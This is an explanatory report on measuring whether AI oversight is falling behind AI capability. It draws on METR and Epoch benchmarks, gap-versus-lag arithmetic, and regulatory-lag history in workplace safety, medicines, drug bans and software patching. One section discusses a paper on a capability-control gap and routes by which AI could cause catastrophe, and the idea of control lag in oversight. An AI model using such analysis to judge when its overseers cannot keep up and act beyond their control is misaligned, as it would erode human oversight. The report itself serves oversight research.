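# Measuring Whether AI Safety and Oversight Are Falling Behind AI Capabilities

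## What does it mean for safety and oversight to fall behind AI capabilities?

Many reports on artificial intelligence say that safety and oversight are falling behind. The claim compares capability with oversight capacity, both of which change over time. Capability is what an AI system can do, as shown by tests or real tasks. Oversight capacity is the ability of developers, outside evaluators and governments to understand, test, monitor, correct and stop AI systems. To check the claim, one has to choose a measure for each and decide whether "behind" means at a lower level, later in time, or growing more slowly. Oversight can be behind in one of these senses but not in another.

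### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The worry that safeguards will fall behind technology is older than computers. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that machines and inventions change first, laws and customs adapt later, and the two fit badly in the meantime. He called this cultural lag. One of his examples was factory accidents. Industrial machinery was injuring American workers in large numbers by about 1870, but most states passed workers' compensation laws only after 1910. Ogburn's lag is the time between two dated events, and historians can disagree about which dates to use.

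David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such delays are hard to remove. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody can foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Because of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, a delay in regulation is not always simply a failure. Regulators who wait may learn things without which they might write the wrong rule.

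The modern version of this idea is the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. The name comes from *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*, a 2011 volume edited by the law professor Gary Marchant and two others. Larry Downes had already made the stronger claim, in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), that technology grows exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Ogburn wrote about a delay, Marchant's title refers to a gap, and Downes compared growth rates.

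A long-standing objection to the idea that oversight falls behind technology is that it treats technology as advancing on its own schedule. But governments influence its pace by funding research and restricting trade, and companies do so by holding products back when they expect trouble. Measures of oversight and capability are therefore not independent. For example, a safety rule that delays a release increases oversight and also lowers the capability in public use for a while.

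### Two yardsticks for capability

Capability is easier to measure than safety or oversight, and two measures of it come up often. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, proposed one of them, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lays out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks, of which there are over a hundred. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timing. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, so that the predicted chance of success falls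 smoothly as tasks get longer. In symbols:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as t increases, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do. It doesn't directly measure how long the model works on its own, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon is also not a sharp cutoff between tasks a model can and can't do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people used for comparison are closer to freelancers seeing the project for the first time than to experienced employees.

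According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In January, the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR has few tasks long enough that the newest models fail them.

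This measurement problem has since got worse. In May 2026 METR added a notice that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Any time horizon estimated in late 2026 therefore needs very wide error bars. Testing is also part of oversight, so a test suite that can no longer bound the newest models' abilities is evidence about oversight as well as capabilities.

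The other yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, using models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI set the arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. In theory, a ten-point step means the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon.

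In September 2024, OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. If the five-point rule of thumb still held, a rise of 14 points a year would mean that the time horizon doubles in a little under four and a half months. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the successors to the first two, now hold the top places.

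A single score hides differences between skills. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Scores also differ from performance on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted index scores into time horizons at 80% reliability and got figures 33 times longer than the task lengths OpenAI reports from its internal research work, and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of that difference is expected, since METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary jobs, and Naam criticizes extrapolation from the measurements more than the measurements themselves. Still,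 someone who measures capabilities by benchmarks will find oversight further behind than someone who measures them by work done.

### Gap, lag and growth rate

If capability and oversight shared a unit, the gap would be the difference between their levels at a given moment. The lag would be the time between capability reaching a given level and oversight reaching the same level. The growth ratio would compare how fast the two are rising.

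To illustrate the difference, suppose capability starts at 1 unit and doubles every 6 months. In one case, oversight follows the same curve 6 months later. In the other, oversight also starts at 1 unit but doubles every 12 months.

| Month | Capability | Oversight on the same curve, 6 months later | Gap | Lag (months) | Oversight doubling every 12 months | Gap | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
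| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 36 | 64 | 32 | 32 | 6 | 8 | 56 | 18 |

When oversight follows the same curve as capability 6 months later, the gap grows from 2 units at month 12 to 8 at month 24 and 32 at month 36. The gap quadruples each year even though the lag stays at 6 months and the growth rates are equal. When oversight doubles only once a year, it falls behind on all three measures: the gap widens, its growth rate is lower, and the lag grows by 6 months every year, so that at month 24 oversight has only reached the level capability passed at month 12. In both cases, capability is at 4 units and oversight at 2 at month 12, so a single measurement then cannot show whether oversight is keeping pace or falling further behind.

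The reverse confusion arises when oversight grows faster than capability in percentage terms but the gap between them still widens. Suppose capability starts at 64 units and doubles every year, while oversight starts at 1 unit and doubles every six months. The gap grows from 63 units to 1,024 over five years, then closes in the sixth. This case comes up whenever a small field grows quickly next to a large one, so we can't conclude much from a high growth rate in safety without knowing the starting levels.

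Epoch AI's scores allow the same arithmetic on real data, because the models of a leader and a follower sit on one scale. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scores 146.1, when the best model available was GPT-5 Pro at 150.3. The leaders had passed 146.1 in April, so Moonshot was 4.2 points and nearly seven months behind. By July 2026 its Kimi K3 had 157.3 against 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, and the leaders had passed that level in March. The gap had grown to 5.2 points while the lag had shrunk to a little over four months. Both could happen because the leaders climbed faster in the first half of 2026 than in the middle of 2025. (Each score is uncertain by two or three points either way, so neither change is firmly established; the arithmetic is the point.)

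Lag has a practical advantage over the gap because it depends less on the scale. To find when a follower reaches a given level, one only needs to know which of two scores is higher. The size of the gap, however, depends on the units. If the invented example is measured in doublings instead of the original units, the gap between capability and its six-month follower is 1 at months 12, 24 and 36. It no longer widens, but only because the units have changed. The choice of scale matters in AI because METR's horizon in hours curves steeply upward, while Epoch AI's index, which covers many of the same models, rises in a nearly straight line.

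In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that there is no right answer here, because no measure of AI capability has steps of constant size in the way degrees Celsius do. Test scores can rank models, but they do not show how much better one is than another. Data on time horizons partly support this. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

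Estimates of how fast time horizons grow seem more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through METR's calculation. A systematic error in those timings as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. The analyst could not test for one bias that might still change it, which is that stronger human experts may have worked on the harder tasks.

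That robustness makes growth ratios appealing, as does their lack of units, which allows the growth of any two quantities to be compared. But the quantity chosen to represent oversight may not track the ability to oversee AI systems. The number of safety papers might double every year, for example, but nobody has shown that this would double our ability to stop a misbehaving system.

### The capability-control gap, and why it has no unit

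The tidiest formal statement of the problem comes from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual paper of October 2026 about routes to catastrophe. They define a capability-control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) represents the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t. C_control(t) represents the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. If C_AI rises faster than C_control, G grows. This follows from the definition, and Sienicki and Sienicki state that it is not evidence that capabilities are actually outpacing control.

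They add a caution that applies to every figure on this subject, which is that the direction of the gap does not show whether control is adequate. Control may still be adequate when the gap widens, if the safeguards started with a comfortable margin. If the arrangement was unsafe all along, a system can be badly protected even when the gap is constant or narrowing. Judging adequacy from the size of G would require a threshold, a value beyond which a particular set of safeguards is no longer good enough against a particular kind of behavior, and they do not claim to know one.

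The timing version of their idea, control lag, is easier to quantify. It occurs when the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems is shorter than the time it takes to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. From December 2025 to June 2026, a new model took the top of Epoch AI's index every 45 days on average. One of METR's horizon evaluations takes at least one to two weeks, which fits within that interval, but writing a regulation takes far longer. Here too, a shorter interval alone proves little, because existing restrictions may already cover the new model and a developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready.

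A deeper problem with the formula is that subtraction requires both quantities to be in the same unit, and neither capability nor oversight has an agreed unit. Capability is measured in hours of human work or index points, while oversight is measured in inspectors, audits, statutes, detection rates and days to fix a fault. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 does not help, because 0.6 on one index has no relation to 0.6 on the other, and the size of the gap depends on the choice of scales. Combining the oversight measures into an average can also hide a failed safeguard, and one failure may be enough to cause harm. A human reviewer can control a system only with usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome, and a staff count measures none of these.

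### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

People use proxies, which are countable things that stand in for a quantity nobody can measure directly. Evaluators of public programs sort proxies by whether they measure a program's resources (inputs), the work it does (outputs) or the effects of that work (outcomes). For a fire service, the budget and number of crews are inputs, inspections are outputs, and deaths in fires are an outcome. For AI oversight, the inputs are mainly money and staff, the outputs are papers, tests and rules, and the outcomes are fewer or smaller harms.

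Inputs are the easiest to count but the furthest removed from the outcomes that matter. A government can double an agency's budget and see no results for two years while the agency recruits. Outputs show that the money produced something, but counting them gives a trivial test the same weight as a decisive one. Outcomes are the slowest and noisiest to measure. A year without a serious AI accident might reflect good safeguards, models too weak to do much damage, or luck, and nobody wants to wait for the worst harms to happen in order to measure them. People also report harms more readily once there is somewhere to report them, so better oversight can increase the number of recorded harms.

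Outcome measures, unlike the other measures, already compare capability with control, because whether a harm occurs depends on both. For example, the share of attempted attacks that get past a model's safeguards shows in a single percentage how strong the attacks are relative to the defenses, without having to convert index points and numbers of inspectors into a common unit. This is close to what Sienicki and Sienicki ask for when they say that capability would have to be expressed through the demands it places on particular safeguards. However, such a figure covers only one safeguard and one kind of attack, and combining many of them into a composite score brings back the problem of weights.

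## How has regulatory lag been measured in other sectors?

Researchers have measured regulatory lag for decades in medicine, workplace safety and drug control. They choose two events and calculate the time between them, then usually average over many cases. The results depend heavily on which events they choose and which cases they include.

### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes the rules that protect American workers from hazards such as falls, unguarded machinery and toxic dust. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has measured how long OSHA takes to issue them. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. For each standard, GAO counted from when OSHA first announced in the Federal Register, the government's official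 journal, that it was working on the standard until it published the final rule there. If OSHA made no such announcement, GAO counted from when the standard first appeared on the agency's published agenda.

On average, an OSHA standard took 93 months (seven years and nine months). The quickest took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolds at construction sites, took 19 years. The nine standards with timetables set by Congress or the courts took about 55 months. Government auditors also found that OSHA's process takes about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012).

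Some of this time goes into work that the law requires. OSHA has to show, industry by industry, that employers can meet a standard and afford to do so. Its staff gather much of the evidence by visiting workplaces, but employers can refuse these visits, and preparing an industry-wide survey and getting it approved takes at least a year. OSHA also set standards aside when it turned to other priorities. The total time a standard took doesn't show how much was work and how much was waiting, and often nobody can tell. In Safety+Health's *A delayed process*, GAO's Revae Moran said that no document explains why the scaffold standard took 19 years.

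Publication is a convenient endpoint for measuring delay, but it doesn't guarantee that workers are any safer. The fastest of the 58 standards, which took 15 months, updated the limits on workers' exposure to chemicals, and a court later threw it out entirely. Congress overturned an ergonomics standard that had taken more than eight years. GAO's average counts both as finished. It includes the benzene standard at 4.2 years because GAO counts from 1983, when OSHA restarted work on it. By then OSHA had already lost twice in court over its earlier benzene standards, and it took seven years after those defeats to issue a permanent one.

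The average also leaves out rules that OSHA never began to revise, because there is no start date to measure from. These lags may be the longest of all. In its first two years the agency adopted many existing industry standards, and by 2012 it had left the vast majority unchanged, despite decades of new machinery.

### Why unfinished cases make lags look short

When GAO reported in April 2012, OSHA was still working on three standards: silica dust, begun in 1997; beryllium, begun in 2000; and walking surfaces, begun in 2003. All three had already taken longer than the average for completed standards, which did not include them. OSHA finally issued the silica standard in 2016. Statisticians call this problem right-censoring. Observation stops before some cases have ended, and the cases still open tend to be the slow ones.

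Suppose an agency starts two rules at the beginning of every year, a simple one that takes two years and a hard one that takes eight. The true average is five years. Someone who averages only the finished rules gets a different answer, which depends on when they look:

| Years since the agency opened | Rules started | Rules finished | Average time of finished rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 2.0 years |
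| 10 | 20 | 12 | 3.5 years |
| 20 | 40 | 32 | 4.4 years |

The average time taken by finished rules can rise even when an agency works at a constant speed. Suppose an agency starts one simple rule and one hard rule at the beginning of each year, and simple rules take two years while hard ones take eight. After five years it has finished only simple rules, so the average is two years. After ten it has finished nine simple rules and three hard ones, so the average is (9 × 2 + 3 × 8) / 12 = 3.5 years, and it keeps rising toward five. Sorting the rules by the year they started makes the agency seem to have sped up instead, because the only finished rules from recent years are simple ones. The bias is worst in a young field, such as AI legislation, where many of the slow cases are still open.

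The usual remedy comes from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends. The Kaplan–Meier method keeps the open cases in the calculation for as long as anyone observed them. It estimates S(t), the proportion of rules still unfinished after t years:

S(t) = the product, over every duration tᵢ up to t, of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of rules that finished after exactly tᵢ years, and nᵢ is the number observed to stay open for at least tᵢ years. In the example, ten years in, 18 rules are at least two years old. Nine of them finished at two years, which leaves half still open. Three hard rules have reached eight years, and all three finished then, which leaves none. The method therefore estimates that half the rules take two years and half take eight, which gives the correct average of five years. It assumes that a rule still open today has the same prospects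 as older rules had at the same age.

OSHA's standards took 70 months on average in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, and GAO saw no clear trend. The agency's age and right-censoring (the omission of unfinished projects) may both affect these averages. Congress created OSHA only in 1970, so a standard finished in 1981 could not have taken much more than ten years, while one finished in 1996 could have taken 19. The average for the 2000s comes from just ten standards and leaves out slow projects, such as silica, that were still open.

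### Has American rulemaking slowed down?

Since about 1990, many American legal scholars have argued that rulemaking has "ossified". On this view, courts, Congress and the White House have added so many procedural demands that agencies take too long to write rules or give up on them. Some explanations of the pacing problem draw on this view. For example, *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data*, by the law professor Wulf Kaal, blames the problem on both slower rulemaking and faster innovation.

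The evidence for a general slowdown in federal rulemaking is weaker than commonly believed. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that their results "largely disconfirm" ossification, the theory that procedural requirements slow rulemaking. Extra procedures even seemed to speed up some rules, though this effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages.

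*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) goes back to 1950, because data that begin in 1983 can't show what happened in the 1970s, when rulemaking supposedly began to slow. It covers 2,792 rules that the Interior Department had proposed by 1990 and 2,718 final rules, and measures the time from proposal to final rule. After 1975, the department's yearly output of rules rose by more than half, and the share of proposals it finished went from nearly 89% to nearly 88%.

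The rules did take longer from 1976 on, however. Before then, the department finished about 80% within 200 days and about 90% within a year. From 1976 on, it finished only about 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and needed roughly two years to reach 90%. Yackee and Yackee don't call this ossification, because a leading proponent of the thesis had himself treated one to two years as normal and five years as troubling. Only 17 of the Interior rules took five years or more. Some of the extra time went into better explanations. Final rules from the National Park Service averaged 849 words in the earlier period and 4,014 in the later one, when agencies had to answer public comments properly.

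The best-known study disputing the claim that rulemaking has ossified found a clear slowdown but concluded that it was tolerable. The study left out withdrawn proposals because agencies often don't report when they abandon a rule, so its Kaplan–Meier curves describe only the rules that agencies finalized.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that timing a rule from its proposal starts too late. Courts reject final rules that a proposal did not adequately foreshadow, so agencies now do much of the work before they propose anything. Pierce cites a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings, by Wendy Wagner and two colleagues, in which the time before the proposal averaged four years and the time after it a year and a half. OSHA's record supports him on this point, since 54 of its 93 months came before the proposal. Still, timing from the proposal leaves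 out the earlier work in both of the eras being compared, so it would hide a slowdown only if that work had come to take longer, and these averages alone can't show that it had.

Pierce's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an average over thousands of rules hides delays in the hundred or so a year that have large economic stakes. Most rules are routine, and nobody claims that routine rules have ossified. He concedes that nobody had timed a large sample of these high-stakes rules from start to finish. Counting rules doesn't settle the matter either. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022) reports that agencies are issuing fewer rules while total regulation grows, and suggests that individual rules have become larger.

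In *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?*, published in The Regulatory Review, Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee measured delay from an earlier starting point, the day a law passes. They matched almost 350 laws that gave the Interior Department new rulemaking powers with the draft rules that followed. The median wait for a draft was just over a year when Congress required a rule and many years when Congress only allowed one. Four years after passage, only about a quarter of the permissive laws had led to a draft, and many never did. An average over both groups would count the department's choice not to use a power as a very long delay.

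### Medicines, and why shorter is not always better

One can measure regulatory lag by comparing when drugs become available in two countries, which avoids having to decide how long approval should take. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) measured the time between a drug becoming available in one country and in the other, for drugs that reached the market between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries at different dates, about twice as many came to Britain first. This difference, the "drug lag", was greatest in five areas, including heart, lung and antibacterial drugs.

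*The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 through 1987, put Britain's lead at 5.1 years for respiratory drugs but only 0.8 years for drugs against infections. The overall lag was 1.9 years in both 1978–1982 and 1983–1987. The number of drugs available in just one country had become much more even, at 70 for Britain and 54 for the United States. The United States was therefore catching up in the number of drugs it lacked, but not in how long it took to get the drugs that both countries had.

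Review time, from application to decision, is a better measure of a regulator's speed than launch date, because a drug also arrives late if its maker applies late. In 1992 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, to charge companies fees that paid for more reviewers. In return the FDA committed to review deadlines, and reviews became much faster. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) compared the FDA with its European and Canadian counterparts for drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. The FDA typically finished its first review soonest, and most drugs approved in both the United States and Europe reached Americans first.

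Slow drug approval does harm. The Cato Institute's 1979 essay *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* points out that the United States approved no new blood-pressure drugs from 1963 to 1973, while Britain kept getting them. Heart disease and stroke were the main cause of death in the United States at the time. Deaths from slow approval are hard to count because nobody records the delay as the cause.

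Fast approval does harm too. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in Britain in 1958 and caused severe birth defects before its maker withdrew it in 1961. Worldwide, it harmed thousands of children. Americans largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for more evidence and never approved it. A drug-lag study of those years would have counted thalidomide as a British lead, but Wardell's comparison leaves it out because it begins in 1962.

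Deadlines may carry a smaller version of the same risk. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a user-fee deadline later had safety problems more often than other drugs, though FDA staff disputed the data. In Wardell's day, Britain combined permissive approvals with closer monitoring of drugs already on sale, so approval times left out some of its oversight.

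An extra month of review is worthwhile as long as it prevents more harm, by catching bad drugs, than it causes by withholding good ones. Extra review stops being worthwhile much sooner for a cancer drug with no alternative than for another sleeping pill. So we can't tell from the length of the lag alone whether a regulator's reviews are too long or too short.

### Banned drugs and their replacements

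New psychoactive substances, or "legal highs", are recreational drugs that the international drug treaties don't cover. The European Union set up an early-warning system for them in 1997. National authorities report each substance they find, experts assess the most worrying ones, and the EU can then require every member state to ban a substance.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2013) measures the EU's procedure for controlling new drugs from a joint report by the EU's drugs and police agencies to the decision by member states' ministers. This took 15 months for the stimulant BZP and 12 for mephedrone. Member states then had another year to change their own laws. In a statement reproduced in IDPC's *European Commission takes decisive action on legal highs* (2013), the Commission said the whole process took two years or more and proposed cutting it to ten months.

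These figures can understate or overstate the delay. Sellers were already in business before the joint report, so users were at risk for longer than the procedure lasted. But 16 member states restricted mephedrone on their own before the EU acted, so the delay for their citizens was shorter than the two-year figure.

The EU did shorten the procedure. *New legislation, bringing faster response to new drugs, applies from today* (2018), a notice from the EU's drugs agency, EMCDDA, gives the deadlines that applied from November 2018. After the agency's initial report, the Commission had two weeks to request a risk assessment, which the agency had to deliver within six weeks. If the Commission then proposed a ban, the European Parliament and the ministers had two months to decide, and member states had six months to apply it, half the previous allowance. These are legal limits, not measured times,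 and they add up to about ten months, excluding the time needed to write the initial report and the Commission's proposal. On 2 July 2024, the EU repealed *Regulation (EU) 2017/2101 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which had set the rules for early warning and risk assessment.

Even a very fast procedure would have covered few of the substances. Member states reported about 230 of them between 2005 and the 2013 assessment, and EU experts assessed the risks of five. Some of the rest disappeared quickly or never met the criteria for EU action, and authorities knew too little about others. Yearly reports tripled, from 24 in 2009 to 73 in 2012. Average lag includes only the cases that regulators handle, so it can fall while the number of neglected cases grows.

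The European Commission found that a ban often led suppliers to develop a replacement. According to EMCDDA's *Responding to new psychoactive substances*, suppliers make substantial profits in the months before a ban, while the risks are still unknown. Bans did not remove the old product either. In a survey of British clubbers, the share who had used mephedrone in the past month fell from 33.6% in 2010 to 25% in 2011, after Britain banned it. Sales shifted toward drug dealers, and the price rose from €14.60 to €24 by 2012. In New Zealand, the share of frequent users who found BZP very easy to get dropped from 98% to 15% when the ban began in 2008, then rose to 44% the next year.

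The American economist Edward Kane had described a similar cycle in banking in the 1970s and early 1980s, which he called the "regulatory dialectic". A rule makes some business less profitable, firms find a way around the rule, regulators respond, and firms adapt again. Kane argued that firms usually adapt faster than regulators, and that lightly regulated firms adapt faster than heavily regulated ones. Firms profit from moving quickly, whereas regulators need legal authority and political agreement before they can act.

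American interest-rate ceilings, which limited what banks could pay savers, are a good example. Money market funds, which the ceilings did not cover, appeared in 1971 and drew in large sums when market rates rose. In 1980 Congress voted to phase out the ceilings, and in 1982 it let banks offer a competing type of account. The lag is nine or eleven years, depending on which law counts as the response. Both laws loosened the rules on banks rather than extending the ceilings to the funds. Kane's theory concerns whether regulators or the firms they regulate adapt faster. It doesn't yield a standard lag, because if every response sets off the next evasion, no event clearly marks the end.

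### Early warnings and early signals

For slow-acting hazards, the delay before a regulator begins work can be far longer than the work itself. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons*, whose first volume appeared in 2001, is an attempt to capture this delay through the histories of fourteen hazards to workers, the public and the environment, ordered by the date of their first early warnings. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is a second volume of the same kind. Slides about the project from CHE (2013), a health and environment group, list the questions that contributors answered for each case, starting with when the first plausible warning came, where the knowledge came from and what societies did with it.

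Asbestos is probably the most famous case, and its measured lag ranges from a few years to a century depending on which events mark the start and end. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported on the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931, 33 years after her report, and banned the remaining uses of asbestos in 1999, 101 years after it. GAO measures from OSHA's own announcements and lists three American asbestos standards that took 2.6, 5.9 and 6.5 years.

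Measuring lag from the first warning gets closer to what people care about, but it relies on hindsight. The agency chose hazards whose effects scientists now understand well, so most of the warnings in these histories turned out to be right. At the time, nobody could be sure which warnings would prove right. If only one warning in ten is correct, a regulator who acts on all of them immediately will impose nine needless restrictions for every real hazard caught. Judging how fast regulators should respond therefore requires a list of the false alarms as well. The second volume has a chapter on false positives, but a set of case histories cannot show how often warnings are false overall.

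Kaal proposes that regulators use data on investments in start-ups, from commercial databases such as CB Insights and PitchBook, to predict which technologies will soon need attention, before any harm occurs. Regulators could then start early and avoid wasting effort on products unlikely to reach the market. The data are plentiful, time-stamped and available as investments are made.

However, investment reflects expected profits, which are only loosely related to harm. The makers of mephedrone, for example, did not need venture capital. Start-up databases also contain little about what large companies develop with their own money. Kaal's proposal might help a regulator decide what to study next, but a funding round would be an odd starting point for measuring regulatory delay, because many well-funded technologies never need a new rule.

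### When a lag figure means something

Anyone measuring lag should define the start and end events before seeing the results. The start has to be something people could recognize when it happened, in every case, including cases that came to nothing. A published notice meets this requirement more easily than a "first credible warning" that a historian identifies decades later. But the regulator decides when to issue the notice, and can shorten the measured lag by announcing work late.

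The stop event should be one that provides actual protection. If a court strikes down the rule or users find the same drug elsewhere, the regulator has finished the procedure without solving the problem. Where harm takes years to appear, researchers may need to report the date of the rule and the date of its effect separately.

Measuring lag also requires a complete list of cases, including open, abandoned and ignored ones, and the list must be long enough to separate routine cases from serious ones. Without the EU's register of new substances, nobody could have noticed how few of those substances were assessed. Medians and Kaplan–Meier curves help with unfinished cases, but no statistical method can recover unrecorded ones.

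Regulatory lag is a useful measure only if the product changes slowly enough that a rule still applies to it when the rule arrives. If sellers have moved on by then, the time taken to ban the old version is a poor measure of how well the regulator is keeping up, and the share of current products under control is a better one. Software also changes quickly, but patching records often give the dates when a flaw was discovered, fixed and first used in an attack. Judging a lag to be too long requires evidence about the harm from acting too early as well as too late. Medicine has some evidence of both kinds, so the debate over drug approval could move beyond counting years.

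## What does the race between software attacks and repairs show about measuring a moving gap?

Software security comes closer than medicine or workplace safety to measuring both sides of a race in the same unit. Attackers and defenders work on the same flaws, and many of these flaws have recorded dates for when the software's maker released a fix (a patch), when attackers first used the flaw, and when users installed the patch. The speed of both sides can therefore be compared in days.

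The dates depend on two public lists. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program (CVE), run by the American nonprofit MITRE, gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list of flaws that attackers have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (KEV). Each KEV entry includes a date by which federal civilian agencies must fix the flaw. According to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*, the catalog had 1,814 entries in early December 2026.

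### Four clocks

Time to exploit runs from the release of a patch to the first known attack that uses the flaw it fixes. Time to patch ends when a user has installed the fix, but companies start counting from different events. Time to detect, or dwell time, runs from a break-in until the victim notices it. Time to recover runs from detection until the victim's systems work normally again. Ransomware groups now try to lengthen recovery by destroying backups.

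Even a measure as simple as dwell time, the time between a break-in and its detection, is hard to measure and interpret. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, publishes the median for the break-ins it investigates. Google Cloud reported a fall from 16 days in 2022 to 10 in 2023, but attributed part of it to ransomware. Attackers who demand money have to announce themselves, so more ransomware shortens the median even if nobody gets better at detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reported a rise from 11 days to 14 in 2025, with a median of 122 days for espionage. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so in such cases investigators may be unable to tell when the intruder got in.

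### How fast attackers move

Mandiant's best-known series is "time to exploit." Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* defines it as the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw before or after its patch comes out.

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
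| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The figures up to 2023 come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* and Information Security Buzz, and the last two come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A value of −7 means that attackers, on average, start using a flaw a week before the software's maker releases a patch. Users can't prevent attacks that start before a patch is released by installing patches faster.

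The average combines zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, with n-days, which they exploit after one does. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) covers 138 flaws from 2023, 97 of them zero-days and 41 n-days. The zero-day share had risen to 70%, from 62% in 2021–22. That shift alone lowers the average. Suppose attackers exploit zero-days an average of 30 days before the patch and n-days an average of 80 days after it. With 62% zero-days, the overall average is about 12 days. With 70%, it is 3 days, though attackers have become no faster at either. The actual drop was larger, and n-day attacks did speed up.

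Mandiant's 2023 figures also miss slow cases, because they count only flaws that had been exploited by the time of the analysis. This right-censoring makes exploitation look faster in recent years. The dates are rough too, because the first attack often goes unreported, or the public record gives only the month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the 2023 figures.

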